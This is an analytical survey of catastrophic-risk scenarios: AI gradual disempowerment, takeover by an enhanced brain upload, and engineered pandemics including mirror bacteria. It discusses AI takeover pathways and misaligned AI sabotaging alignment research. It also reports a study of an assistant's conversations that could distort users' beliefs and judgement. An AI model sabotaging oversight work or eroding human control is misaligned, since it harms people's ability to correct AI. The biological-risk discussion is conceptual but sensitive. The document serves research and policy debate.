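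Kasirzadeh's collapse and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both are slow and involve many AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) merges them, defining gradual loss of control as a weakening of society that ends in a critical event but illustrating it with AI displacing human labour. They differ in most other respects:

| | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
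|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Causes many separate harms | Does useful work better than people |
| Trigger | A shock to a weakened society | None needed |
| Institutions at the end | Broken | Working, but not for people |
| Possible early sign | More frequent and more serious crises | Fewer decisions that depend on people |

A government could also worsen the gradual loss of human control while trying to prevent a different risk. For example, putting capable AI in charge of the power grid might make blackouts less likely, but it would transfer another role from humans to AI.

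### Would everyone lose control?

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax anything AI earned for itself. Human customers would still decide which cultural products sold. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two dangers rather than as a separate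 one.

Each of Davidson's safeguards depends on an institution that AI might also change. Shares have value only while a state enforces property rights. Customers' tastes come partly from their culture, which AI would largely produce. Formal authority can outlast real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. But the history of the monarchy also supports Davidson, because rulers tend to notice when they are losing power and usually resist. English kings lost power partly through open conflict. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.

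Davidson also constructed a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, selling AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People who let the AI pursue its own aims some of the time do better than those who refuse. They adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement, and most of them stop choosing AI that tells them unwelcome truths. This scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, but Davidson thinks millions of AI systems working on the problem would probably either fix it or, if they were badly misaligned, sabotage the work. Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, lists expecting future AI to solve the problem as a common way of avoiding the argument. That expectation leaves open whose AI would solve the problem. An AI that faithfully served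 a ministry might have no reason to recommend that the ministry give up power.

### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only reinforcing feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. Societies also produce balancing feedback, which counteracts change, as when workers who lose their jobs vote for a party that promises to restrict AI. Jedlička thinks that omitting this feedback makes a smooth slide into disempowerment look much more likely than it is.

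Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk of losing their jobs are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and opponents who have lost work or independence to it. Countries with different institutions would also adopt AI at different speeds, so disempowerment might not happen everywhere.

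His main proposal is the "social singularity", a break in the development of society caused by the expectation of superintelligence. This break could come before superintelligence itself. If enough people believed that AI was about to take control, they might force governments to stop its development, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

The criticism that Kasirzadeh models only reinforcing feedback is slightly too strong. Her illustration of the accumulative pathway allows for temporary recoveries, and she assumes that society's ability to correct itself declines as harms build up. Citizens in her account also resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She doesn't explain why resistance should usually fail. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolution.

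The Luddites are an awkward precedent for Jedlička because they lost and the looms spread. They had some bargaining power because factories still needed workers. If AI removes that need, resistance is most likely to succeed early, before most people have a strong reason to join it. Jedlička concedes that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that people could still lose control permanently. He doesn't say when resistance would be strong enough to decide the outcome. His argument widens the range of possible futures but doesn't show that disempowerment is improbable.

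*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people notice when AI weakens their judgement. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common serious problem, was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users sent romantic messages word for word as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me".

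Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more approval than average, which is a reason not to rely on individual users to object. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, but a change in who sent feedback might explain the increase. The study measured the potential for harm to individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people losing their place in whole institutions. A person can make excellent decisions with an AI's help and still have no influence over the government. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two problems are linked, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully.

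Institutional change is harder to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of human control until they had given up their authority, and notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition. Without one, researchers can't easily tell whether an officer is using AI to help make a decision or merely approving one that AI has made. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how visible crises draw political attention away from slow losses of influence.

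### Must a catastrophe be an event?

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single event, "the decisive moment of human history", and not a series of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh's collapse could meet this condition because it has a trigger, but gradual disempowerment might have no decisive moment. Ord does recognise slow threats, and contrasts the gradual process of climate change with the sudden danger of nuclear war. The disagreement is about whether a slow process can itself be the catastrophe or can only lead to one.

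One of the definitions that Greaves considers allows for a slow catastrophe. It compares the expected value of humanity's future at two times, where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their objective chances. An existential catastrophe has occurred between the two times if this value has fallen by more than a fraction α (alpha) of what was originally at stake. Greaves suggests that 50% or 90% would be a reasonable choice for α. Suppose that the slow transfer of power to AI removes 2% of the remaining value each year. After n years the fraction lost is

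1 − 0.98^n

This passes 50% in year 35 and 90% in year 114. A catastrophe has then occurred over the period as a whole, although no year was much worse than any other. The date depends on the choice of α, so there is no reason to look for a special event in year 35.

A gradual loss of control can still have a point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. If they could restore it at the start of the process but can't at the end, there must have been a last time when they could. Ord's decisive moment can therefore exist without being an event that anyone would recognise. It might be the retirement of the last engineers who could run a power grid without AI, or an election after which no government could realistically switch off its AI systems. The moment may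 be impossible to identify exactly, because whether an action is "available" depends on how much cooperation one thinks people are capable of. It could also come at different times in different countries.

Greaves's example of a "secret lock-in" shows how people could miss an existential catastrophe. In the example, a dictatorship takes over the world, and its opponents keep hoping to overthrow it. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that AI has made the regime permanent. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens when the regime takes power, not when people discover that they can't remove it. Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to recognise, since there might be no takeover to alert people and no inner circle that knew what had happened.

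### Gradual loss of control on the five measures

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, harm grows for years before the trigger, which is the attack on the power grids. Those years provide useful warning only if someone recognises that the separate problems are connected. Gradual disempowerment has no trigger, so the nearest equivalent to warning time is the period between the first measurable loss of influence and the point of no return. That period could last decades if AI spreads slowly.

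Disempowerment takes similarly long to reach global scale, because companies and governments have to adopt AI one role at a time. In the perfect storm scenario, the harms take years to spread around the world, but the final collapse is fast. Davidson thinks this slowness makes work on gradual disempowerment less urgent than work on takeovers, since people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it.

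Ordinary incentives drive both versions, though the perfect storm also involves criminals and hostile states. Incentives can undermine a countermeasure, for instance when companies move to a country with weaker rules, but without the advance planning that a hostile superintelligence could use to defeat it. A tax or law that changed the incentives might therefore work if enough countries adopted it.

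Disempowerment could become irreversible while living standards were still rising. In the perfect storm scenario, the damage is visible well before the point of no return. Even after the blackouts, restoring electricity and order might prevent permanent collapse.

Collapse and gradual disempowerment differ most in the prospects for recovery. Survivors of a collapse would face hunger and war, but much of the AI that had harmed them would no longer be running. Under gradual disempowerment, most people might live comfortably, at least at first, with their cities and technology intact. To regain control, they would have to replace the systems that ran their economy and government, possibly after forgetting how to do the work themselves.

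## Takeover by an enhanced upload

In Bostrom's 2002 scenario, a person whose brain has been turned into software becomes a superintelligence and takes over the world. Uploading could also lead to a less visible catastrophe, in which people replace themselves with emulations that behave normally but experience nothing.

### How to make an upload

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a three-stage method. First, a laboratory preserves a brain with chemicals, cuts it into very thin slices and images them finely enough to show the connections between nerve cells, or neurons. This scanning destroys the brain. Software then translates the images into a model by tracing each neuron through the stack, identifying its type and connections, and estimating how it responds to signals. Finally, a computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated or robotic body.

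The aim is an emulation, which is stricter than a simulation. If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t and I is the input from its senses, the brain follows some rule f:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour as the brain, while an emulation also has to follow the same rule internally, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned to imitate someone's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

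Emulating a brain would require knowing what its parts do and how they connect, but not understanding how it produces thought. This works only if brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which finer details don't affect the result. Computers have it, because the exact current in a circuit doesn't matter as long as it counts as a 0 or a 1. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains lack it too, emulation may be impossible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside each cell.

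### From upload to takeover

Bostrom supposes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. Their owners could enhance them by running them faster, giving them more computing power or streamlining their design. Beyond some point, an enhanced upload could start improving itself, perhaps so quickly that it became superhuman while everyone else stayed at roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies and prevent anyone else from uploading. Bostrom classifies this outcome as a "shriek" because the future would reflect one egoist's preferences and realise only a small part of what was possible.

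The feedback loop is the same as in a rapid AI takeoff, except that uploads supply the research effort. An upload begins with an adult's education and human values, so its makers don't have to specify a goal from scratch. This makes a takeover by something with wholly alien aims less likely, but it doesn't protect against an upload of someone who already wanted power. Enhancement could also change the person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that most experimental changes to an emulation's software would leave it impaired or mentally ill.

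A brain may be harder to redesign than an AI system. Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it works, so the first upload's owners might have little idea how to make it more intelligent. They could run it faster, but a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast has the same blind spots and still has to wait for physical experiments.

Trial and error could partly make up for this. Shulman describes giving thousands or millions of copies different training or altered software, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. But some improvements take a long time to test. If each trial requires a year of experience and the copies run at five times human speed, one generation takes about ten weeks and ten generations take two years. Bostrom's scenario is therefore most plausible if a few simple changes produce large gains.

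### Armies and markets of copies

Even an upload that never became smarter could gain power by copying itself. A skilled worker takes two decades to raise and train, but a copy of a skilled upload needs only hardware to run on. Shulman suggests saving an upload when it is at its most alert, starting a fresh copy for each short task and deleting that copy afterwards. Many people would object to being deleted, but some would not, perhaps because they regarded the other copies as themselves or cared more about a shared cause. Shulman calls groups of such uploads superorganisms and expects them to outcompete uploads that insist on surviving.

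The greatest danger is political, because a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one person whose loyalty it had tested exhaustively. It could replace each copy after a short period of work, before experience changed the copy's views. Each of the other residents might have one such copy watching them.

Superorganisms might also start wars that nobody else would risk. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but leads to retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regrow from a tenth of its former size in log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. If the population doubled every three weeks, as fast as the economy might in Shulman's account, this would take about ten weeks. The copies' loyalty could also prevent wars, since rival states could let joint teams of copies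 inspect each other's territory without fearing that the inspectors would change sides or leak secrets.

The economist Robin Hanson expects a less centralised world. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", that compete for work. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said that ems could run at different speeds to suit different tasks, and that factories could build them quickly enough for their population and economy to grow very fast. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Copies that learn different jobs would also grow apart, and constantly resetting them to keep their values identical would throw away what they had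 learned. Hanson concedes that copies might form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that covers the world.

His objection is stronger against a superorganism that wins through trade than against one that wins by force. An economy is less productive if its workers keep forgetting what they have learned, but a guard can still protect a building without remembering last week. Hanson's market also needs someone to enforce property rights, and if the police are all copies of one person, that person may decide whose property gets protected.

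Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also see property rights as crucial, especially rights over computing power. If thieves can easily take over other people's computers, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics, for example because an ambitious upload could spread onto stolen machines. If owners can keep their computers secure, Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe and favour developing it openly.

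They also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) gives a rough estimate that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. By its central estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, far too few to replace a large army. If emulation arrived only after computing power had grown a thousandfold, the same calculation implies that two million emulations could be running almost at once.

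Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, though less confidently, that laboratories should scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. A store of scans from many people would allow a larger population of emulations to start together. The first upload would then be less likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

### Emulations without consciousness

The other upload catastrophe could happen without a takeover or a hostile upload. People have their brains scanned because they want to live longer or can't compete with cheap emulated workers. The emulations remember their families, do their jobs and report that they feel fine, which persuades others to follow. But if the emulations aren't conscious, nobody will be left to enjoy or suffer anything once everyone has uploaded.

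Whether this could happen depends on what consciousness is. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, meaning how it responds to inputs, affects other states and produces behaviour. On this view, computer chips could have the same mental states as neurons if they did the same things, which philosophers call multiple realizability. A sufficiently faithful emulation would then be conscious, so the catastrophe could occur only if the emulation was inaccurate in a way that affected consciousness.

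The catastrophe is possible even with a perfect emulation if consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or how it is physically built. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain on a computer no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes anything wet. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system. Under this theory, an ordinary computer might lack the right pattern whatever software it runs.

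The philosopher David Chalmers defends the functionalist conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so if their consciousness faded, they would keep sincerely describing vivid experiences they no longer had. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind. But someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can accept that this would happen, however strange it seems.

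Testing emulations would not settle whether they are conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. But an unconscious emulation would pass the same behavioural tests, and Hanson told Gizmodo that it could "do as well at arguing that it's conscious" as the original person. People might therefore go ahead with uploading because of tests that cannot detect a lack of consciousness.

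Consciousness could also disappear if functionalism is true. Shulman summarises a 2004 argument by Bostrom in which the first emulations are conscious, but competition gradually removes whatever doesn't help them work. They might lose humour and happiness first, and eventually conscious experience. This argument requires only that an unconscious system could do the same work at least as well. A functionalist can accept that, because the altered emulations would no longer function internally as human brains do.

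Even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the original. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on a similar case, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. If the second group is right, everyone who uploads dies, but humanity's potential might still survive because there would be conscious successors with human memories and values.

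### The state of the science

Most recent progress has been with fruit flies. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a fly brain with about 140,000 neurons, and others used it to build a working model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the model was simple. Every neuron had the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection was the number of contacts between two neurons multiplied by a single constant. Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming, and that its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model did not fly, learn or court a mate.

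In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a model of a fly's brain with 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly's behaviour was 91% accurate, but that the model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. A more complete map, of an adult male fly, followed in September. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it contains 166,700 neurons and covers both the brain and the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

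Hobbyists soon used the new map to make virtual flies appear to play video games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code was public and found that most didn't show a complete loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber had in effect learned a single track.

Even realistic movement is weak evidence of a realistic brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly's body the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked convincingly.

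No one has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. The MICrONS project recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, but people are still correcting errors in the map. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that volume and has around 70 million neurons.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons:

86,000,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 614,000

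That is roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly has. A human brain has around 170 trillion connections, or 3.4 million times as many as the fly model, which has about 50 million.

Computers can already handle simplified models of this size. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the researchers had to estimate the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of connections. The simulation therefore lacked the detailed wiring that might store memories.

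Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out much of what an emulation needs. It would show which neurons connect, but not exactly how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how readily each neuron fires. Electron microscopes, which produced the fly maps, also reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties. Researchers can try to infer these properties from recordings of living brains. However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every firing of at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with 302 neurons.

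The omission that matters most for a takeover is the set of rules by which connections between neurons change with experience. Without those rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn, so it couldn't carry out a research project, let alone design its successor. Small errors in the rules could also have large effects over time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the likely result to long-term drug use, with the person still recognisable but altered in mood, learning and personality.

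Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish is possible within three to eight years. His optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take another 20 to 50 years. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy particular people, so an upload in the sense used here would take longer.

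### Upload takeover on the five measures

Human brain emulation would probably come with years of warning, because scientists would have to succeed with simpler animals first, and scanning a human brain within a year might take 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand workers. But observers still would not know which upload would attempt a takeover, and its owner could enhance it in secret.

Bostrom's upload could reach global scale quickly if its improvements came easily. It would struggle on current hardware, because *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an upload would cost $20,000–80,000 an hour to run and would be at most about five times as fast as a human brain. At that rate, running one upload continuously for a year would cost $175–700 million. Replacement by unconscious emulations could take decades, because people would have to adopt the technology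 one by one.

An enhanced upload that takes over is an agent with a plan, like the AI in a rapid takeoff, but its motives are human, and other people might be able to predict them or bargain with it. Competition and mistaken beliefs, rather than an agent's plan, drive the replacement of conscious people.

In a takeover, the point of no return comes when the upload can stop rivals from catching up, which might be before it harms anyone. In the replacement scenario, it comes when the remaining conscious people are too few or too powerless to reverse the change, and there might never be any visible damage.

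An upload doesn't age and can keep backups, so people could not rely on an uploaded ruler's death to end its regime. After a complete replacement, no conscious people would be left to recover. Any people who had refused to upload might rebuild if the emulations left them enough land and resources.

AI now seems much more likely than uploading to come first. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, about 20 years before Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. Even if their forecast is a decade too early, the order stays the same. Superintelligent AI could then speed up work on uploading, but preserving tissue, scanning it and testing the method on mice would probably still take a year or more in total. The first upload would therefore enter a world that already had more capable minds, and would have little chance of surpassing them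 without their help. A ruler who already controlled such AI might still want to be uploaded to stay in power indefinitely. The replacement of conscious people doesn't depend on uploads coming first, and AI could hasten it by making uploading cheap.

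## Engineered pandemics

A pathogen spreads by copying itself, as a hostile upload might, but it does not plan. An engineered pandemic could kill much of humanity within months. Killing everyone would be far harder, because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect and may never reach the most isolated. Hypothetical mirror bacteria may be an exception, because they would not depend on people to spread.

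### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that each infected person infects. The generation time is the average interval between a person catching a disease and passing it on. Together they determine how fast an epidemic grows:

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R

If each person infects three others and the generation time is five days, infections double about every 3.2 days. If each person infects fewer than one other on average, the epidemic shrinks.

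Suppose that 100 people have a disease and that infections double every three days. If nothing slowed it, the number of doublings needed to reach all eight billion people would be

log₂(8,000,000,000 / 100) ≈ 26.3

which takes 79 days. For most of that time the epidemic would look small. On day 49, only about one person in a thousand would have caught the disease. Almost everyone else would catch it in the last 30 days.

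The incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms, affects how soon anyone notices an outbreak. In 2003 people with SARS were most infectious after they became ill, so health workers could find and isolate them, and the outbreak ended after about 8,000 known cases. People with COVID-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick was not enough. The infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, doesn't appear in the growth formula, but it can still affect growth because a deadly disease may frighten people into avoiding each other sooner.

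No real epidemic would keep doubling for 79 days. People who recover are usually immune for a while, so an infected person meets fewer and fewer people who can catch the disease. If R starts at 2, growth stops once half the population is immune. People also stay at home or wear masks, and governments close schools and borders. Most people keep meeting the same relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so a disease can spread through one town and still take weeks to reach the next.

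### From most people to everyone

Because immunity builds up, an epidemic ends before it reaches everyone. In the simplest standard model, the share of people who never catch the disease, s, satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

| R at the start | Share never infected | People never infected, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
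| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |

In the model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and nobody takes precautions. Both assumptions exaggerate the spread. But immunity can fade, and a disease that also infects animals could return and infect people it missed the first time.

Some infected people would survive as well. If a disease infected 95% of the world and killed 95% of those people, about 780 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1750.

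Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that some of the worst traits a disease can have exist separately in nature. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and chickenpox can reach more than 95% of a population, but no known disease combines the worst levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment. They also cite the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population to European diseases, and a species of rat on Christmas Island that disease drove extinct. However, a species confined to one island is much easier to wipe out than one that lives on every continent.

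Isolation has protected whole populations. The 1918 influenza reached almost every part of the world, but American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from it. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship brought the disease, about a fifth of the population died. But isolation has to last as long as the danger. An island that depends on imported fuel and medicine might have to reopen its ports too early, and its people would have no immunity.

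Evolution may also limit the death toll, because a strain that kills quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favours milder ones. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years somewhat milder strains had taken over, though these still killed most infected rabbits. The trade-off between lethality and spread is also weak when death comes long after transmission, as with untreated HIV. A deliberately altered pathogen might start out deadlier than natural selection would favour and cause most of its deaths before selection had much effect.

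### Estimates of the extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons and research in three ways. One was an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based another estimate on an earlier study of research on potential pandemic pathogens. That study put the annual chance of an accident in the United States causing a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, multiplied the result by four to include other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe.

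They also extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Casualties in both roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three, so the chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is

5,000,000,000^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would lead to extinction. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave a risk about a third as large.

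| Method | Chance of extinction, over roughly a century |
|---|---|
| Survey | 2% |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Extrapolation from attacks and wars | 0.005–0.014% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey measured opinions, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes may be more worried than most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the one-in-10,000 assumption "somewhat arbitrary", and changing it to one in 100 would raise the laboratory estimate a hundredfold. The terrorism estimate extrapolates from attacks that killed few people to one that kills most of humanity, and it combines contagious diseases with poisons, which can't spread from person to person.

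The calculations based on past events also leave out future changes in technology. Cheaper biotechnology, or AI that could advise an attacker, might raise the risk, while better vaccines might lower it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that the true risk could differ from their estimates by many orders of magnitude.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

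In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, warned against doing so. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. Immune systems mostly recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might not detect mirror-image ones or be able to break them down. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, so a mirror bacterium would need no special ability to invade, and could do harm simply by multiplying. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it.

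The usual limits on a pandemic would then be much weaker. Mirror bacteria could live in soil and water and infect many species, so they would not run out of hosts when most people were dead or immune. Killing a person quickly would do little to slow their spread, because they would not need that person to spread. Closing a port would not keep out bacteria that wildlife or ocean currents could carry. People who escaped infection might still lose their crops.

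Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare the likely infections to rare inherited disorders that disable part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and reversed chirality would probably impair more of the immune system than either disorder does. The comparison is imperfect because the parts of the immune system that still worked might partly compensate.

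Food would be the main limit on mirror bacteria. Many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them, but others have no handedness, so Cooper and Sweere expect the bacteria to grow slowly instead of starving. The bacteria would spread only if they multiplied faster than they died, which nobody can measure directly because mirror bacteria don't exist. Cooper helped write the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that several of the warning's other authors advise.

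Even the worst case in the warning about mirror bacteria is not human extinction, since lethal infections in many species would not necessarily kill every person. The argument that the bacteria could prevent recovery is stronger, because they might never go away.

### Doubts and the policy response

Critics question how soon anyone could build a mirror bacterium and how dangerous it would be. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, argues in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. The laboratory took nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein, and researchers can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu also notes that some complex carbohydrates in bacteria are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune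 response than isolated mirror molecules.

In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) collected experts' opinions. One expert, the Cornell materials scientist Richard Robinson, considers much of the concern speculative because nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable or competitive outside a laboratory.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point to evidence that the immune system would have some defences against mirror microbes. The anthrax bacterium has an outer coating made of right-handed amino acids, and animals can produce antibodies against it. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, in which case other life may be able to cope with them, but stress that there is no evidence for this. They still conclude that the risks of creating mirror organisms far outweigh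 the benefits.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop held in Washington in September 2025. Participants disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, and some emphasised how little evidence there was for assessing the threat.

The main policy dispute is about when to impose restrictions. Adamala and colleagues want to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria now and restrict some of the components it would require, while still allowing work on mirror molecules for medicine. Zhu considers research bans premature and proposes waiting until scientists first assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu expects there to be time to write rules after that, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. But Adamala and colleagues think the same method would work for a mirror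 cell once chemists could make mirror versions of the parts. Waiting is therefore safe only if chemists are still far from making those mirror parts when the first ordinary cell is assembled.

Official advisers have mostly favoured caution. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, recommends international action, such as a global forum, to agree on limits well before anyone can cross them. Neither recommendation is legally binding.

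*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms and that experts think doing so would take another 10–30 years. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) describes a symposium in Japan where speakers discussed possible benefits, including new drugs and materials, as well as the risks.

### Defences

Early detection gives every other defence more time. If infections double every three days, noticing a disease at 100 infections instead of 100,000 gains about 30 days. Health authorities in several countries look for pathogens in sewage, and some also test waste from aircraft. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, but it may miss one that is still rare.

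Well-fitting respirators help against any airborne disease, even one that nobody has identified. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others on average (R = 2), protective measures stop the growth once they prevent more than half of infections. Nurses, power-station operators and food suppliers need respirators most because they can't stay at home, so countries need stockpiles before a pandemic begins. Many hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020.

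Vaccines take longer. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to reduce this to 100 days. In the 79-day example, a vaccine ready in 100 days would still be three weeks too late, not counting the time needed to make and distribute billions of doses. If protective measures lengthened the doubling time to six days, the same growth would take 158 days.

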